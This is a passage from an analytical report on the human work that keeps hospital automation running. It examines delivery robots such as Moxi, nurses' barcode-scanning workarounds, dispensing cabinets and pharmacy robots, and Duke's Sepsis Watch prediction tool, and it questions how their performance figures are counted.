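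The MultiCare nurses' complaints were about an earlier model of Moxi. Diligent unveiled Moxi 2.0 in October 2025 and is taking orders for it, according to The Robot Report.

### What a task count includes

Diligent reports that its robots have completed over 1.3 million tasks since 2019. Nearly 100 of them have worked in more than 25 hospital systems. Hospitals probably wouldn't have used the robots that often if they got nothing from them, but the task count doesn't measure how much of the work the robots did alone.

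To interpret Diligent's total of 1.3 million tasks, a buyer would need to know what the company counts as a task and when it considers one complete. For some of them, a handler might have steered the robot into the lift, or a nurse might have gone to find it and carried the package the rest of the way. Proof News does not report how Diligent counts, so the total might also include test runs and the candy deliveries at Good Samaritan.

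Even a success rate would not be conclusive, as the earlier example of Robots A and B showed. A cumulative total is even less informative because it leaves out failed tasks. It also can't go down, so a fleet that is getting less reliable will still have a higher total next year.

Writers nevertheless use such totals as evidence of performance. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a review article, cites an earlier count of more than 500,000 Moxi deliveries as "demonstrating practical viability" in demanding hospitals. The count supports that claim if "viable" means that hospitals can get deliveries done with the robot and whatever help it needs, but it does not measure how autonomous the robot is.

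### The people paid to help

*Charting Nurse-led Innovation* (2025), published by the Delaware health system ChristianaCare, gives an unusually frank account of the labour behind robot deliveries. It covers three robots at a hospital with nine floors, 43 lift bays and more than 2,000 doors. The document does not name the manufacturer, but the robots fit the description of Moxi, with a single arm, digital eyes and locking drawers. Between April 2022 and August 2025, the robots made more than 48,600 deliveries and travelled 8,300 miles.

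The hospital also employed clinical robot associates, who used remote controls to get the robots through lifts and manual doors and to reroute them when they stalled or went wrong. At the launch, two full-time associates looked after two robots. In 2023, two associates looked after three robots, and from 2024 one associate covered all three between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. The falling ratio of associates to robots suggests that the robots needed less help over time, or at least that the hospital was willing to provide less.

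These associates worked inside the hospital. There is less evidence about people who watch or steer robots remotely, apart from the property-software blog's description of Aethon's monitoring team in Pittsburgh. A hospital would be especially likely to overlook a remote operator, because nobody on the ward would see them helping.

ChristianaCare found that deliveries were about five minutes faster on average when associates supported the robots. The number of tasks stayed about the same, but there were fewer extreme delays. This comparison resembles the staffing test proposed earlier.

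The comparison is imperfect, though. After April 2024 the robots could ride the lifts alone, but only between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m., when the building was quieter. If the associates mostly worked in the busy daytime hours, the five-minute difference may understate how much they helped. Ward staff may also have helped the robots when no associate was on duty. The 2024 timetable left three hours a day with neither an associate nor independent lift travel, so somebody presumably had to press the buttons if a robot needed to change floors during those hours.

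With help from nurses at the hospital, Birkhoff, Merring and colleagues (2024) watched 89 robot deliveries from start to finish over 33 hours for *Integrating Collaborative Robots into a Complex Hospital Setting*. They concluded that the robots "required human support to function adequately" in such a complicated and unpredictable place. The study was qualitative, so it is useful for describing that support, not for estimating how often the robots needed it. It took place in late 2022, before the robots could use the lifts by themselves.

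The vendor's logs recorded each robot's path, its travel and loading times, and whether each task succeeded, failed or stalled. Hospital staff also walked the robots' routes and found delays that the logs didn't show, such as long pauses at doorways and repeated attempts to trigger a badge reader. In response, the hospital changed the timing of doors and rerouted some deliveries. It also kept a shared log of problems, which the project team reviewed every week.

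At ChristianaCare, much of the help was visible to overseers. The helpers had job titles, a project team expected to hear about problems, and a $1.5 million research grant paid for people to look for them. A kitchen worker in the Danish basement had none of this. Not every hospital is as unaware of the help its robots need as the theory allows, but few hospitals will watch three delivery robots as closely as this research project did.

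People also helped the robot in earlier trials in Texas. In *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice*, Tietze and McBride (2020) report on a study of Moxi that the American Nurses Association carried out with Diligent at three hospitals. At the Dallas hospital, the nurses in charge of each shift filled in forms listing the supplies and procedures patients would need. Diligent's engineers then programmed the robot to deliver the right things at the right times.

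In the Houston trial, Moxi checked the signs outside patients' rooms that warn of a high risk of falling. The hospital reported that every sign matched the electronic record within 30 to 45 minutes of a change. A report drawn from the records helped "Moxi and technical staff" keep the signs and records aligned, so the 100% figure reflects the work of both the robot and its technicians. This may be a good way to prevent falls, but a hospital that bought only the robot should not expect the same result.

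### Time and walking saved

Most of the favourable evidence concerns the staff time that robots save. Nursing CE Central's *You've Got Moxi* repeats Diligent's figures for two Illinois hospitals. At Edward Hospital, Moxi made 7,298 deliveries and saved staff 4,125.5 hours. At Elmhurst Hospital, it made 9,813 deliveries and saved 5,345 hours. This works out at about 34 minutes saved per delivery at Edward and 33 at Elmhurst.

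That seems a long time for an errand. At ChristianaCare, 8,300 miles over 48,600 deliveries averages about 0.17 miles each, or 275 metres, which a person can walk in three or four minutes. Even with the walk back and a wait for the lift, few such trips would take a person half an hour. The median delivery there took the robot 32 minutes, close to the time that Diligent's figures imply a nurse would save. Diligent may have assumed that an errand takes a nurse as long as it takes a robot, or the errands in Illinois may have been unusually long, but the published totals aren't enough to tell.

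Other figures are no easier to check. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital robots bolstering nurses energy, time* repeats a report that two Moxis at a hospital in Virginia had saved about 600 hours in roughly two months, but gives no method. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* cites a pilot in which Moxi delivered medication four times faster than staff did, but the comparison relied on anecdotal evidence from the staff. The same review of earlier research mentions a 2011 study of the TUG robot, in which the pharmacy took less time to print labels and prepare orders as well as to deliver them. The robot doesn't print labels, but it may have freed technicians to do so sooner, or the pharmacy may have reorganised its work around it.

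Longer trials would help, but *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that researchers have tested few hospital robots in the field for long periods. It gives a 125-day medication delivery pilot on two units as one example.

To work out the net time saved, a hospital would have to subtract the time people spend loading and unloading the robot, looking for deliveries, rescuing the robot when it gets stuck, and accompanying it. ChristianaCare's figures allow a rough estimate of how much accompanying the robots matters. Its robots together averaged about 40 deliveries a day. One associate working seven hours a day adds 420 minutes of labour, so each delivery would have to save someone about 10 or 11 minutes to offset the associate's time. This estimate assumes that the associate worked every day and that deliveries were spread evenly over the three years. It also counts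 an associate's minute as equal to a nurse's, although the robot may be meant to free people whose time is scarcer.

ChristianaCare could not do the full calculation because it had not measured at the start how long errands took or how often nurses left their units. It did find that pharmacy technicians could stay at their benches preparing drugs when they no longer had to deliver the ones that wouldn't fit in the tube system, and that the robots were useful for moving medical records at night. Nurses gained less. A robot might leave insulin at the central nurses' station, which would be logged as a successful delivery, but the nurse who needed it then had to search for it or phone the pharmacy.

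Nurses in Singapore had similar doubts about Florence, a humanoid robot that brought medicines and small items to patients' beds and measured their vital signs. For *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2024) held group discussions with 11 nurses, who said that fetching an item, loading it into the robot and sending it off through a dashboard was more cumbersome than carrying it to the patient. Research assistants had sent the robot out during the trial, so the nurses were judging work they would do later.

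The patients were more enthusiastic. Of the 53 who completed a survey, 83% were confident that Florence could do its tasks well, although half reported long waits because it made navigation errors or failed to detect their faces. A hospital that measured only patient satisfaction would have learned little about the work involved in running Florence.

A nurse on an errand can also notice patients who need help. Ross Koppel, who led the study of barcode workarounds described earlier, told Proof News that a nurse in a corridor may see a patient struggling, hear someone gasp or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor. Calculations of time saved count all of that walking as waste.

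ChristianaCare's nurses also made frequent trips that nobody had planned for, to borrow supplies from neighbouring units because their own stores were too small. The night nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study went looking for linen in much the same way. To send a robot instead, a nurse would have to phone a colleague, who would stop work, call the robot, wait for it and load it. ChristianaCare estimated that a three-minute errand might take 15 minutes this way. The hospital noticed how much its units depended on borrowing only when nurses resisted using the robots. It then began to set up central supply rooms.

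## Fieldwork on barcode scanning and pharmacy automation

A bypassed barcode check is harder to notice than a stuck delivery robot, because the patient still gets a tablet and the software may store an ordinary record. To find out how nurses use scanners, researchers have had to watch them in person during medication rounds.

### Fifteen workarounds in five hospitals

Koppel and colleagues studied barcode workarounds between 2003 and 2006 at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and at four hospitals in one East Coast health system. They could find no full list of these workarounds. They thought no single method would uncover behaviour so closely tied to medication errors, so they combined five methods.

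The researchers carried out 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses at two of the hospitals. They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists, nursing leaders and IT staff, some of them at a sixth hospital. They also sat in on meetings about the scanners and read a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals. At the Midwestern hospital they took part in a failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team goes through a process step by step and lists what could go wrong, why, and what would follow. The team listed 202 possible failures, 92 of them connected with the barcode system.

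The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, someone skips a step, such as scanning the wristband or reading the drug's label. In one, someone does steps in the wrong order, typically documenting a dose before the patient has swallowed it. In the other seven, someone adds or changes a step in a way the hospital has not authorised.

Copied wristbands belong to this last group. Besides medication carts, the researchers found copies on doorjambs, clipboards and the scanners themselves, and in supply rooms. Some nurses kept copies on a belt ring or wore several around a sleeve, which meant they could complete the scan without going near a patient.

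Some nurses prepared and scanned drugs for several patients in one batch, then carried them together in their pockets or on a cart. A nurse doing this might scan the right patient's wristband but hand over another patient's tablets. Others took tablets out of their packets, stuck the barcodes to a sleeve or the cart, and scanned them all at once. Any tablets the patient couldn't take stayed on the cart without labels, and more accumulated as the cart went from room to room.

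A nurse who needs four 50 mg tablets for one dose is supposed to scan four packets. Some nurses scanned one packet four times, which is harmless if all four are the same. But one of the unscanned packets might hold a different strength or a similar-looking drug, and the scanner could not detect it.

The record also showed wrong doses when the hospital didn't stock the size ordered. If a patient needs 4 mg of morphine and the syringe holds 10 mg, scanning the syringe documents 10 mg. To correct the entry, the nurse has to take extra steps and give a reason. Some nurses gave the correct 4 mg and left the record at 10 mg. The patient is unharmed at first, but the next doctor to read the chart will think they received two and a half times as much morphine as they did.

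### Why the nurses did it

Koppel and colleagues linked the workarounds to 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Patients chewed, soaked or removed their wristbands. Drug barcodes were crinkled, torn or covered by another label, in some cases a reminder to scan the barcode. Computer carts were too big for patients' rooms. Staff whose batteries had died during use began keeping their machines on charge all the time, which wore the batteries out faster. One health system had to replace all of its batteries as a result.

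Most workarounds had several possible causes. Giving a drug without scanning it, for example, was linked to 19 of the 31 causes. A manager who bans one workaround may therefore just push nurses towards another, especially if the scanner still doesn't work. None of the workarounds the researchers identified was malicious.

### What the logs recorded

In December 2005, the East Coast hospitals' systems recorded 307,698 drug administrations. Staff overrode the drug check in 31,772 of them, or 10.3%, and the patient identification check in 6,035 of 142,203 instances, or 4.2%. These counts exclude overrides with ambiguous reasons and those that came from charting a dose late. (One intermediate patient figure in the paper is smaller than the final count and is probably a misprint, but the percentage matches the totals.)

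For 24,620 drug overrides, about three-quarters of them, the reason staff entered was only that the barcode wouldn't scan, not whether the problem was the label, the scanner or something else. A safety committee could tell from this that something was badly wrong, but not what to fix. Staff entered more useful reasons for the 6,035 patient overrides, of which 3,631 involved a missing or unreadable wristband and 1,334 involved equipment trouble such as a flat battery or a broken scanner.

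Koppel and colleagues warn against reading their override rates as workaround rates. They list the methods that revealed each of the 15 types of workaround. Direct observation helped reveal 13 types, and the logs helped reveal only three: skipped patient scans, skipped drug scans, and partial doses documented as full ones.

The table below compares some of the practices. The paper doesn't match individual observed doses to log entries, so the middle column is an inference from how the systems work.

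| Practice | What the record probably shows | Did the logs help reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse doesn't scan the wristband | An override with a reason | Yes |
| Nurse doesn't scan the drug | An override with a reason | Yes |
| Nurse gives part of a dose and documents all of it | A full dose, unless the nurse corrects or explains it | Yes |
| Nurse scans a copied wristband | A valid patient scan | No |
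| Nurse carries several patients' scanned drugs together | Valid scans for each patient | No |
| Nurse scans one packet several times | The right number of valid drug scans | No |
| Nurse documents a dose before the patient takes it | A completed dose | No |

The logs record even partial doses inconsistently. They contained 1,098 drug overrides in which the available dose or formulation didn't match the order, so the mismatch was common. But that total leaves out cases where a nurse scans the 10 mg syringe and enters nothing more.

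The override rate is a poor way to compare wards because nurses can avoid overrides by scanning copies of wristbands. If nurses on one ward override the scan when a wristband is unreadable and nurses on another scan a copy, the second ward will have fewer overrides and a better scanning rate, so a manager might ask the first to learn from it. An analyst who already suspected copying could look for odd timing, such as scans seconds apart for patients at opposite ends of the ward.

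Koppel and colleagues, however, describe the workarounds and their causes as "neither rare nor secret". Staff reported them often, vendors knew of many, and the committees that oversaw the scanners discussed them routinely. But a committee can know that nurses copy wristbands without knowing how many of last month's scans came from copies.

The research shows that the practices existed, but not which were most common or did the most harm. Nurses knew that someone was watching, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual. The researchers could also have missed workarounds that a ward had come to treat as normal good practice.

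The scanners also did some good. Over a year in 2006 and 2007, users apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 alerts from the East Coast systems about a mismatched drug or patient, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. Nobody checked how many of these mismatches would have become real errors, but some surely would have.

The equipment in this study is now about 20 years old, but barcode workarounds are still a problem. The US safety organisation ECRI named them as one of its two most urgent concerns for 2024, according to McKnight's, which covers long-term care.

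### A Norwegian hospital with no logs to read

For *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (2021), Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues studied the first hospital in Norway to introduce the technology. A pharmacist and a pharmacy student followed 44 nurses on two wards as they gave 884 medications to 213 patients. The observers filled in a structured form on a tablet and wrote up field notes after each round.

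The study counted policy deviations, which include both workarounds, such as skipping a scan to save time, and mistakes, such as putting the wrong dose in a drawer. Deviations affected 66% of patients when nurses prepared the drugs and 71% when they gave them. Because these figures include mistakes, the share of patients affected by workarounds may be lower.

Nurses scanned 80% of wristbands and 71% of medications. Of the 259 medications they didn't scan, 196 (about three-quarters) had no barcode. If the hospital had counted only drugs with a barcode, as the Leapfrog Group does in the United States, its drug-scanning rate would have been 91%. That rate is a fairer measure of the nurses' behaviour but a worse measure of how well the system protects patients, because it leaves out the drugs the system can't check.

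Many of the missing barcodes resulted from how the hospital prepared drugs. Ward nurses packed and labelled single doses themselves and put them in a small drawer for each patient, usually for a colleague on the next shift to give. For 70 patients, at least one dose had no barcode label. Some nurses kept out-of-date labels to reuse instead of printing new ones. Inhalers and infusion bags didn't fit in the drawers, so nurses had to fetch them during the round from a medication room some distance away.

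The bedside scanner was attached by a cable to a laptop on a bulky cart. Nurses with one or two drugs to give often left the cart in the corridor, scanned the drugs there and went in without scanning the patient's wristband. The laptop's battery was low in 13% of observations.

Managers at this hospital had no routine way to find any of this out, because the system provided neither override logs nor scanning statistics. Several nurses admitted they didn't scan every day, and some said they were scanning because the observers were there, so the usual scanning rates were probably lower than the observed 71% and 80%. The observers' presence is less likely to have affected the preparation errors, since nurses on an earlier shift had usually filled the drawers before the observers arrived.

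Mulac and colleagues also saw scanning prevent errors. For 11 patients, about 5%, it stopped a nurse from giving a wrong drug that somebody had put in the drawer. Another time, an observer had to step in when a nurse was about to give a drug that looked like the right one. Nurses who leave the scanner in the corridor may save a few minutes, but they lose this protection.

### Workarounds that keep the check intact

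Whether a departure from procedure is dangerous depends on what it does to the check. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* (2022), break the check down into four parts:

1. The nurse confirms that the patient's barcode belongs to this patient, for example by asking for a name and date of birth.
2. The nurse scans that barcode to open the right medication record.
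3. The nurse scans the drug to confirm that it matches the record.
4. The nurse does all this for one patient at a time.

The nurse also has to finish scanning before giving the drug and pay attention to any alert. A workaround "nullifies" the protection if it leaves out any of the check's four parts, but not if it departs from the rules and still completes them all. For example, if a wristband has come off, the check still works if the nurse asks the patient to confirm the details printed on it before scanning it.

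A nurse who scans a copied barcode, as in the opening example, may still check the patient's identity by reading the name on the copy and confirming it with the patient. That check is lost if the nurse just grabs the nearest copy. Both produce the same valid scan, so an overseer can't tell from the data which happened. Punishing every use of a copied barcode would also punish nurses who did the check, while ignoring them all would let the dangerous practice continue.

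Lichtner and Dowding call nurses "mindful" when they think about what they are doing and question the technology. They point out that a nurse can follow every step and still give the wrong drug. If a doctor has entered an order in the wrong patient's record, the scanner will confirm that the drug matches the order. Only someone who knows the patient and finds the order strange is likely to stop. On this view, a hospital that trains nurses to trust the scanner could make this kind of error more likely.

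The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often nurses' workarounds are mindful. A nurse's confidence is also weak evidence of safety, since people who mix up two patients usually feel sure at the time. In Norway, scanning blocked wrong drugs that a colleague had in each case already handled and presumably thought were right. The four-part test is more useful than the word "mindful" because an observer can see whether a nurse completes each part, but not how thoughtful the nurse is.

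### What nurses say and what they report

The Australian study *I know I shouldn't but …* suggests that overseers who asked nurses about their workarounds would get unreliable answers. Its researchers observed 91 shifts and held 46 interviews and seven focus groups for a doctoral thesis completed in 2014. One nurse said in a private interview that they never used workarounds, although the researchers had seen them use some. In a group discussion with senior staff, the same nurse agreed that workarounds were a normal part of the job. Others lowered their voices or began by wondering whether they should be talking about the subject.

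Some of the practices resemble those in the American hospitals. Nurses put each patient's tablets in a medicine cup, covered it, wrote the bed number on a scrap of paper and lined up the cups to take round one after another. Customs varied by ward, and temporary nurses learned to follow each ward's own. A few wards discouraged workarounds, and nurses elsewhere remarked that the staff on one of them often worked through their breaks and stayed late.

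The gap described earlier between giving a drug and signing for it can harm patients. Roberts, Kinlay and colleagues (2023), in *Nurses’ Medication Administration Workarounds when Using Electronic Systems*, searched ten years of incident reports from three Sydney hospitals. Of the 3,440 reports that mentioned the electronic medication system or related terms, they found 109 in which a nurse had deliberately not documented a dose at the time it was given. In 86 of these, the actual or potential result was an extra dose. A second nurse who sees no signature may well conclude that the patient hasn't had the drug.

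The three hospitals together produced about 11 reports a year. The fieldwork suggests that late signing is far more common than this, though the hospitals it covered may not be comparable with these three. At least 70% of the reports described a consequence that reached the patient, as one would expect if staff mostly report a late signature when something goes wrong. Many reports also had too little detail to explain the nurse's behaviour. Roberts and colleagues had planned to include only cases in which a nurse was getting around an obstacle, but they had to widen their definition because the descriptions didn't show this clearly enough.

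Staff also have to keep medication records in line with what patients take. In Norway, which has been developing a national shared medication list, hospital staff still ask patients at the bedside which drugs they use and how much, then correct the list. Researchers call this upkeep repair work, as in the title of *Repair Work in Electronic Medication Management* (2025). A shared list still needs this work because it doesn't update itself when patients change what they take.

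### A drug cabinet in a children's intensive care unit

Dispensing cabinets produce more detailed records than most scanners. In March 2019, a children's hospital in Sydney installed one in its intensive care unit, partly to keep better track of controlled drugs such as strong opioids. Lichtner, Prgomet and colleagues studied it in *Automatic dispensing cabinets and governance of controlled drugs* (2021). They compared 54 hours of observations in the medication room, interviews with 19 nurses and with pharmacy staff and management, six months of incident reports and paper drug registers, and three months of the cabinet's own logs.

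The cabinet could not hold every controlled drug. Liquids in multidose bottles, patients' own drugs and drugs awaiting disposal had to stay in a safe, and nurses recorded them on paper. Anyone monitoring controlled drugs through the cabinet's reports would see only part of the supply.

One liquid drug, clobazam, needed refrigeration, so the unit kept it in the cabinet's fridge. The drawers for controlled drugs required two people's fingerprints, but the fridge didn't, so a nurse who opened it for something else could take clobazam without a witness. The unit therefore had nurses record clobazam on paper, and it set up a workaround on the cabinet to alert them to the different procedure. An incident report showed that this arrangement could lead to errors. Still, a member of staff considered it an improvement, because the unit had previously kept the drug in an unlocked fridge.

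Staff accounts were consistent with the logs, the paper registers and direct observation. Staff said they usually resolved differences between the recorded and actual stock within a day, and the logged times ranged from 30 seconds to 21 hours. They also said multidose liquids caused more discrepancies than single doses, and the paper registers showed the same pattern. Nurses described trouble returning a drug or recording leftover medicine after closing a transaction, and observers saw colleagues struggle with the same tasks.

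On other points, the nurses' accounts differed from what the observers recorded. Some nurses complained of having to queue for the cabinet, but the observers rarely saw a queue. Nurses also thought the cabinet was quicker than the safe, but in the timed observations, taking out and preparing a drug took a median of 331 seconds with the cabinet and 208 with the safe. The researchers warn against making much of this difference, since the samples were small and the cabinet and safe held different types of drug.

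The logs also had weaknesses. Nurses had to give a reason when they corrected a discrepancy, and they usually entered "error", which, like the American nurses' unspecified scanning failures, explained little. If one nurse forgot to log out, the next could take a drug under the first nurse's name, leaving a complete entry that named the wrong person. Lichtner and colleagues warn of an "illusion of completeness", because a pharmacist on another floor who reads a full electronic record has little reason to doubt it.

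In other respects, the cabinet made work more visible. Nurses had to count the stock without seeing the expected number, and the screen prompted them to recount if the figures didn't match. The paper registers showed the expected balance during the count, which made it easier to copy it down without checking the stock properly. Managers received a daily list of discrepancies instead of waiting for an audit. The study therefore doesn't support a general claim that automation hides what staff do. The cabinet revealed counting mistakes much sooner, but it was a poor guide to why they had happened.

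### Who restocks and unjams a pharmacy robot

Dispensing robots in central pharmacies stay in one room, but they also need plenty of help. Two British hospital pharmacies, 20 miles apart and under the same chief pharmacist, installed one each in 2004 and 2005. Researchers observed the pharmacies for 20 days and did 41 interviews. They divided the staff into pharmacists, technicians, and assistants. The assistants looked after the stock and needed no previous training.

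The assistants restocked the robots but, unlike the technicians and pharmacists, had not helped plan the installation. They had previously put deliveries straight onto shelves, but now had to feed boxes in one at a time because a single mechanical arm did both the storing and the picking. The software put orders for waiting patients first, ward orders second and restocking last. Boxes piled up on trolleys and on the floor. One assistant began work at seven instead of nine to load the robot before it got busy, and others sometimes missed breaks or stayed late.

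Technicians cleared the jams when boxes got stuck on the conveyor belts or the robot's arm seized up among the shelves, and the pharmacies kept ladders nearby for this. The technicians took courses on fixing the robots and cleared system errors every morning. If they couldn't solve a problem, they and the pharmacists agreed on a workaround to use until the vendor's engineers arrived.

Assistants loading the robot at the back were often the first to notice a jam, but they didn't have the passwords to deal with it, so they had to walk to the front and find a technician. The researchers watched one assistant do this when a box had slipped out of position. The technician nudged it back in a few seconds. It was the fifth time that day the assistant had needed to fetch someone. A log might show these jams as five short stoppages, but it wouldn't show the walking and waiting.

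Looking after the robot improved the technicians' standing. They got training and new responsibilities, and a pharmacist admitted that the pharmacy would be stuck if the chief technician left. The kitchen workers in the Danish basement did similar caretaking without any of those rewards. In the British pharmacies, managers valued the technicians' repairs but overlooked the assistants' extra work around the same machine. One manager later said that in their enthusiasm they "forgot about" the assistants.

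Technicians and pharmacists had their own workaround for slow orders, which was to go to the terminal at the back and release the drug through a chute meant for emergencies. They got the drug sooner, but this interrupted the assistants, who then had to wait longer. Large ward orders had also been delaying service at the counter, so a pharmacist reprogrammed the robot to reject any request for more than nine of one item. The assistants then had to collect those orders by hand.

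The robots met the pharmacies' own targets, making dispensing more efficient and lowering the overall error rate. But those targets did not include the assistants' longer days. To work out a robot's full cost, a buyer would have had to count this staff time as well as the prescriptions dispensed. The full cost can't be calculated from the fieldwork because the researchers described jams without counting them. The pharmacies' experience also may not be typical, since they belonged to one organisation and had bought their robots at a discount in return for taking part in research.

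The robots introduced a new kind of error too. After the vendor fitted a longer loading belt, the robot sometimes delivered the wrong medicine. Technicians and pharmacists assumed that the robot couldn't be at fault and began to stand over the assistants as they loaded it. A manager said that once they looked closely, it "wasn't surprising" that the assistants had trouble, because features of the system made accurate loading difficult. The pharmacies had not solved the problem when the fieldwork ended. Their procedures included a final check by a pharmacist or an accredited technician, who could catch a wrong box before it reached a patient. If they swapped the box and nobody recorded the error, it would be missing from the pharmacy's error figures.

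## Fieldwork on clinical prediction tools and AI

A clinical prediction model produces a number about a patient, which has no effect until a clinician acts on it. Much of the work staff do to support these models is therefore persuading someone else to act. The best-documented case is Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced in its emergency department in November 2018.

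### From a score to a phone call

Sepsis Watch estimates the chance that an adult patient will meet Duke's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. As Sandhu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), the developers built it from the records of 42,000 hospital stays. It combines fixed facts, such as age and earlier illnesses, with changing ones, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given. The model recalculates every score hourly, and a separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria.

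The results go to a nurse on the rapid response team, which helps deteriorating patients all over the hospital. The nurse carries a tablet that shows each emergency patient as a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the criteria, red means high risk, orange medium risk and yellow low risk. The emergency doctors don't see the cards.

Duke's original procedure required the nurse to phone the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about every black or red card. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to a treatment page and wrote a note in the health record. Over the next few hours, the nurse checked that the emergency staff had taken the right blood tests and given antibiotics. If the doctor disagreed, the nurse moved the card to a page of screened patients.

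*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the developers' own account, gives the red cards a positive predictive value of 20%, meaning that one flag in five turns out to be right. For every five red-card patients a nurse phones about, the nurse can expect four not to develop sepsis. Nurses had a fair number of calls to make. The team's implementation study, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020), reports that during a silent trial before the launch, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and about seven were at high risk.

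### Why Duke put a nurse in the middle

The developers had seen staff dismiss most of the alerts that an earlier warning system at Duke sent them directly. That system produced pop-ups in the health record, more than 100 a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, reports that nurses dismissed 63.4% of the system's alerts. The two figures may cover different sets of alerts.

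Sendak and colleagues explain in their implementation study that staff who were already tired of alerts seemed the wrong people to receive more. Rapid response nurses knew sepsis well, and there were few enough of them to train in person. Duke's clinicians also believed that most failures of sepsis care came from poor follow-up, not missed diagnoses. Unlike a pop-up, a nurse who stayed with the case could follow up on the later steps of treatment.

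The model's scores also came without explanations. The developers had accepted this in return for better predictions, partly because the standard treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever the cause. They left the diagnosis to the doctor and worked with regulatory officials to make sure Sepsis Watch counted as decision support, not a diagnostic device.

Emergency doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person on the phone. One compared the nurse who phoned to an air traffic controller who collects information and relays it to the right people. Another complained that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when it contained nothing new. Calls get attention because they interrupt, so both doctors could be right.

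### Repair work

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied what the nurses had to do to make this arrangement work. Their research at Duke included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Outside funders paid for it, but Elish also co-wrote both of the developers' papers, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

Duke asked nurses to phone senior doctors they mostly didn't know about patients the nurses hadn't seen, which reversed the usual chain of command. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes one nurse who recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?" Some doctors didn't know what the programme was when the calls began. Others feared that a patient they had decided not to treat would develop sepsis and sue them.

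Nurses were supposed to phone a doctor immediately about each high-risk patient, but those who did had trouble with busy doctors. They began to avoid calling during shift changes and to discuss several patients in one call. They opened by asking how the doctor was, partly to find out whether it was a good time to talk. Hao writes that they decided to make only one call a day, whereas Sandhu and colleagues describe nurses grouping patients by area of the department. The second account is easier to believe, because a single daily call would waste most of a four-hour warning.

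Holding back a call is a workaround, and it loses time. Nurses also sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to phone. Sandhu and colleagues warn that such delays could undo some of the benefit of an early prediction. But a doctor in the middle of a resuscitation won't act on an early call anyway. We can't tell from interviews whether doctors' closer attention to the later calls outweighed the lost time.

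Before phoning a doctor, nurses read the patient's chart, a step the developers had not planned. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the rapid response nurses, told WIRED, in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, that when doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer". So the nurses looked for clinical evidence themselves. When a doctor agreed to treat, the nurse's reading of the chart may have persuaded them more than the score did.

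Some staff filled the gap with wrong explanations. One nurse mistakenly believed that the software searched the record for keywords. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. The developers changed their training and documentation after hearing about the problems.

Elish and Watkins call the nurses' efforts "repair work". According to Data & Society, the research institute that published their 2020 report, a new AI system breaks existing working relationships, and people have to mend them before the technology can work as intended. The term covers more than silent correction. It also includes the five minutes a nurse might spend winning over a sceptical doctor when the score may have been right all along. That labour can also be invisible and tiring. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* quotes a reporter for STAT, a health news site,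 who calls the effort "difficult and emotional" and a further strain on the nurses' well-being.

Duke made part of the work official by creating the role of Sepsis Watch nurse, training people for it and giving them a way to send feedback from the tablet. It had not planned for much of what the nurses did, but many of them enjoyed the detective work and took pride in the role.

### How the model gets the credit

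The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, says Duke has doubled its compliance with a three-hour treatment standard since the tool went live. Hospitals report their results on this standard to the federal agency that runs Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. The claim does not establish how much of the improvement came from the model.

Elish and Watkins themselves wondered whether care improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis fresh in doctors' minds, and not because of the alerts, according to Royer's (2020) summary of their report, *Repairing Innovation*. One doctor's account supports this. In an interview with Sandhu and colleagues, the doctor described becoming much more aware of sepsis and imagining the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs "looking down on me". A doctor in that state of mind might treat a patient sooner even if the model had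 missed them. The nurses' follow-up could also have raised compliance without any help from the predictions.

Comparing results before and after the launch can't separate these effects, because the model, the calls and the follow-up all started at the same time. The developers registered a clinical trial with this before-and-after design. They had considered randomising patients, but they had one hospital and a small team of intensively trained nurses, who could easily have applied what they learned with one group of patients to the other. A study could isolate the model's contribution by having nurses at some hospitals phone and follow up using a simple checklist, while nurses at other hospitals did the same using the model.

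The model may also have received credit for detecting infections that doctors already suspected. Its developers deliberately included treatments and tests that clinicians order when they are worried about infection, because these inputs improved its predictions. One emergency doctor said that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. In such a case, the software would seem to have caught sepsis before the formal diagnosis, although the doctor had thought of infection first.

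Before Duke launched Sepsis Watch, 62% of its emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics within three hours and 90% had blood cultures taken. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, presents both figures as improvements that resulted from the tool, even though it also describes them as dating from before the tool's introduction. A hospital that relied on the review would credit Sepsis Watch with care that doctors and nurses gave without it.

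The committee that oversaw Sepsis Watch received a weekly report showing how many patients appeared on the app, how long they stayed on its first page, how many moved to the treatment page and how many received each part of the treatment on time. It didn't show how many calls the nurses made or how long they spent reading charts. If a patient stayed on the first page for a long time, a nurse might have been building a case, waiting for a better moment to phone or busy with an emergency on another floor.

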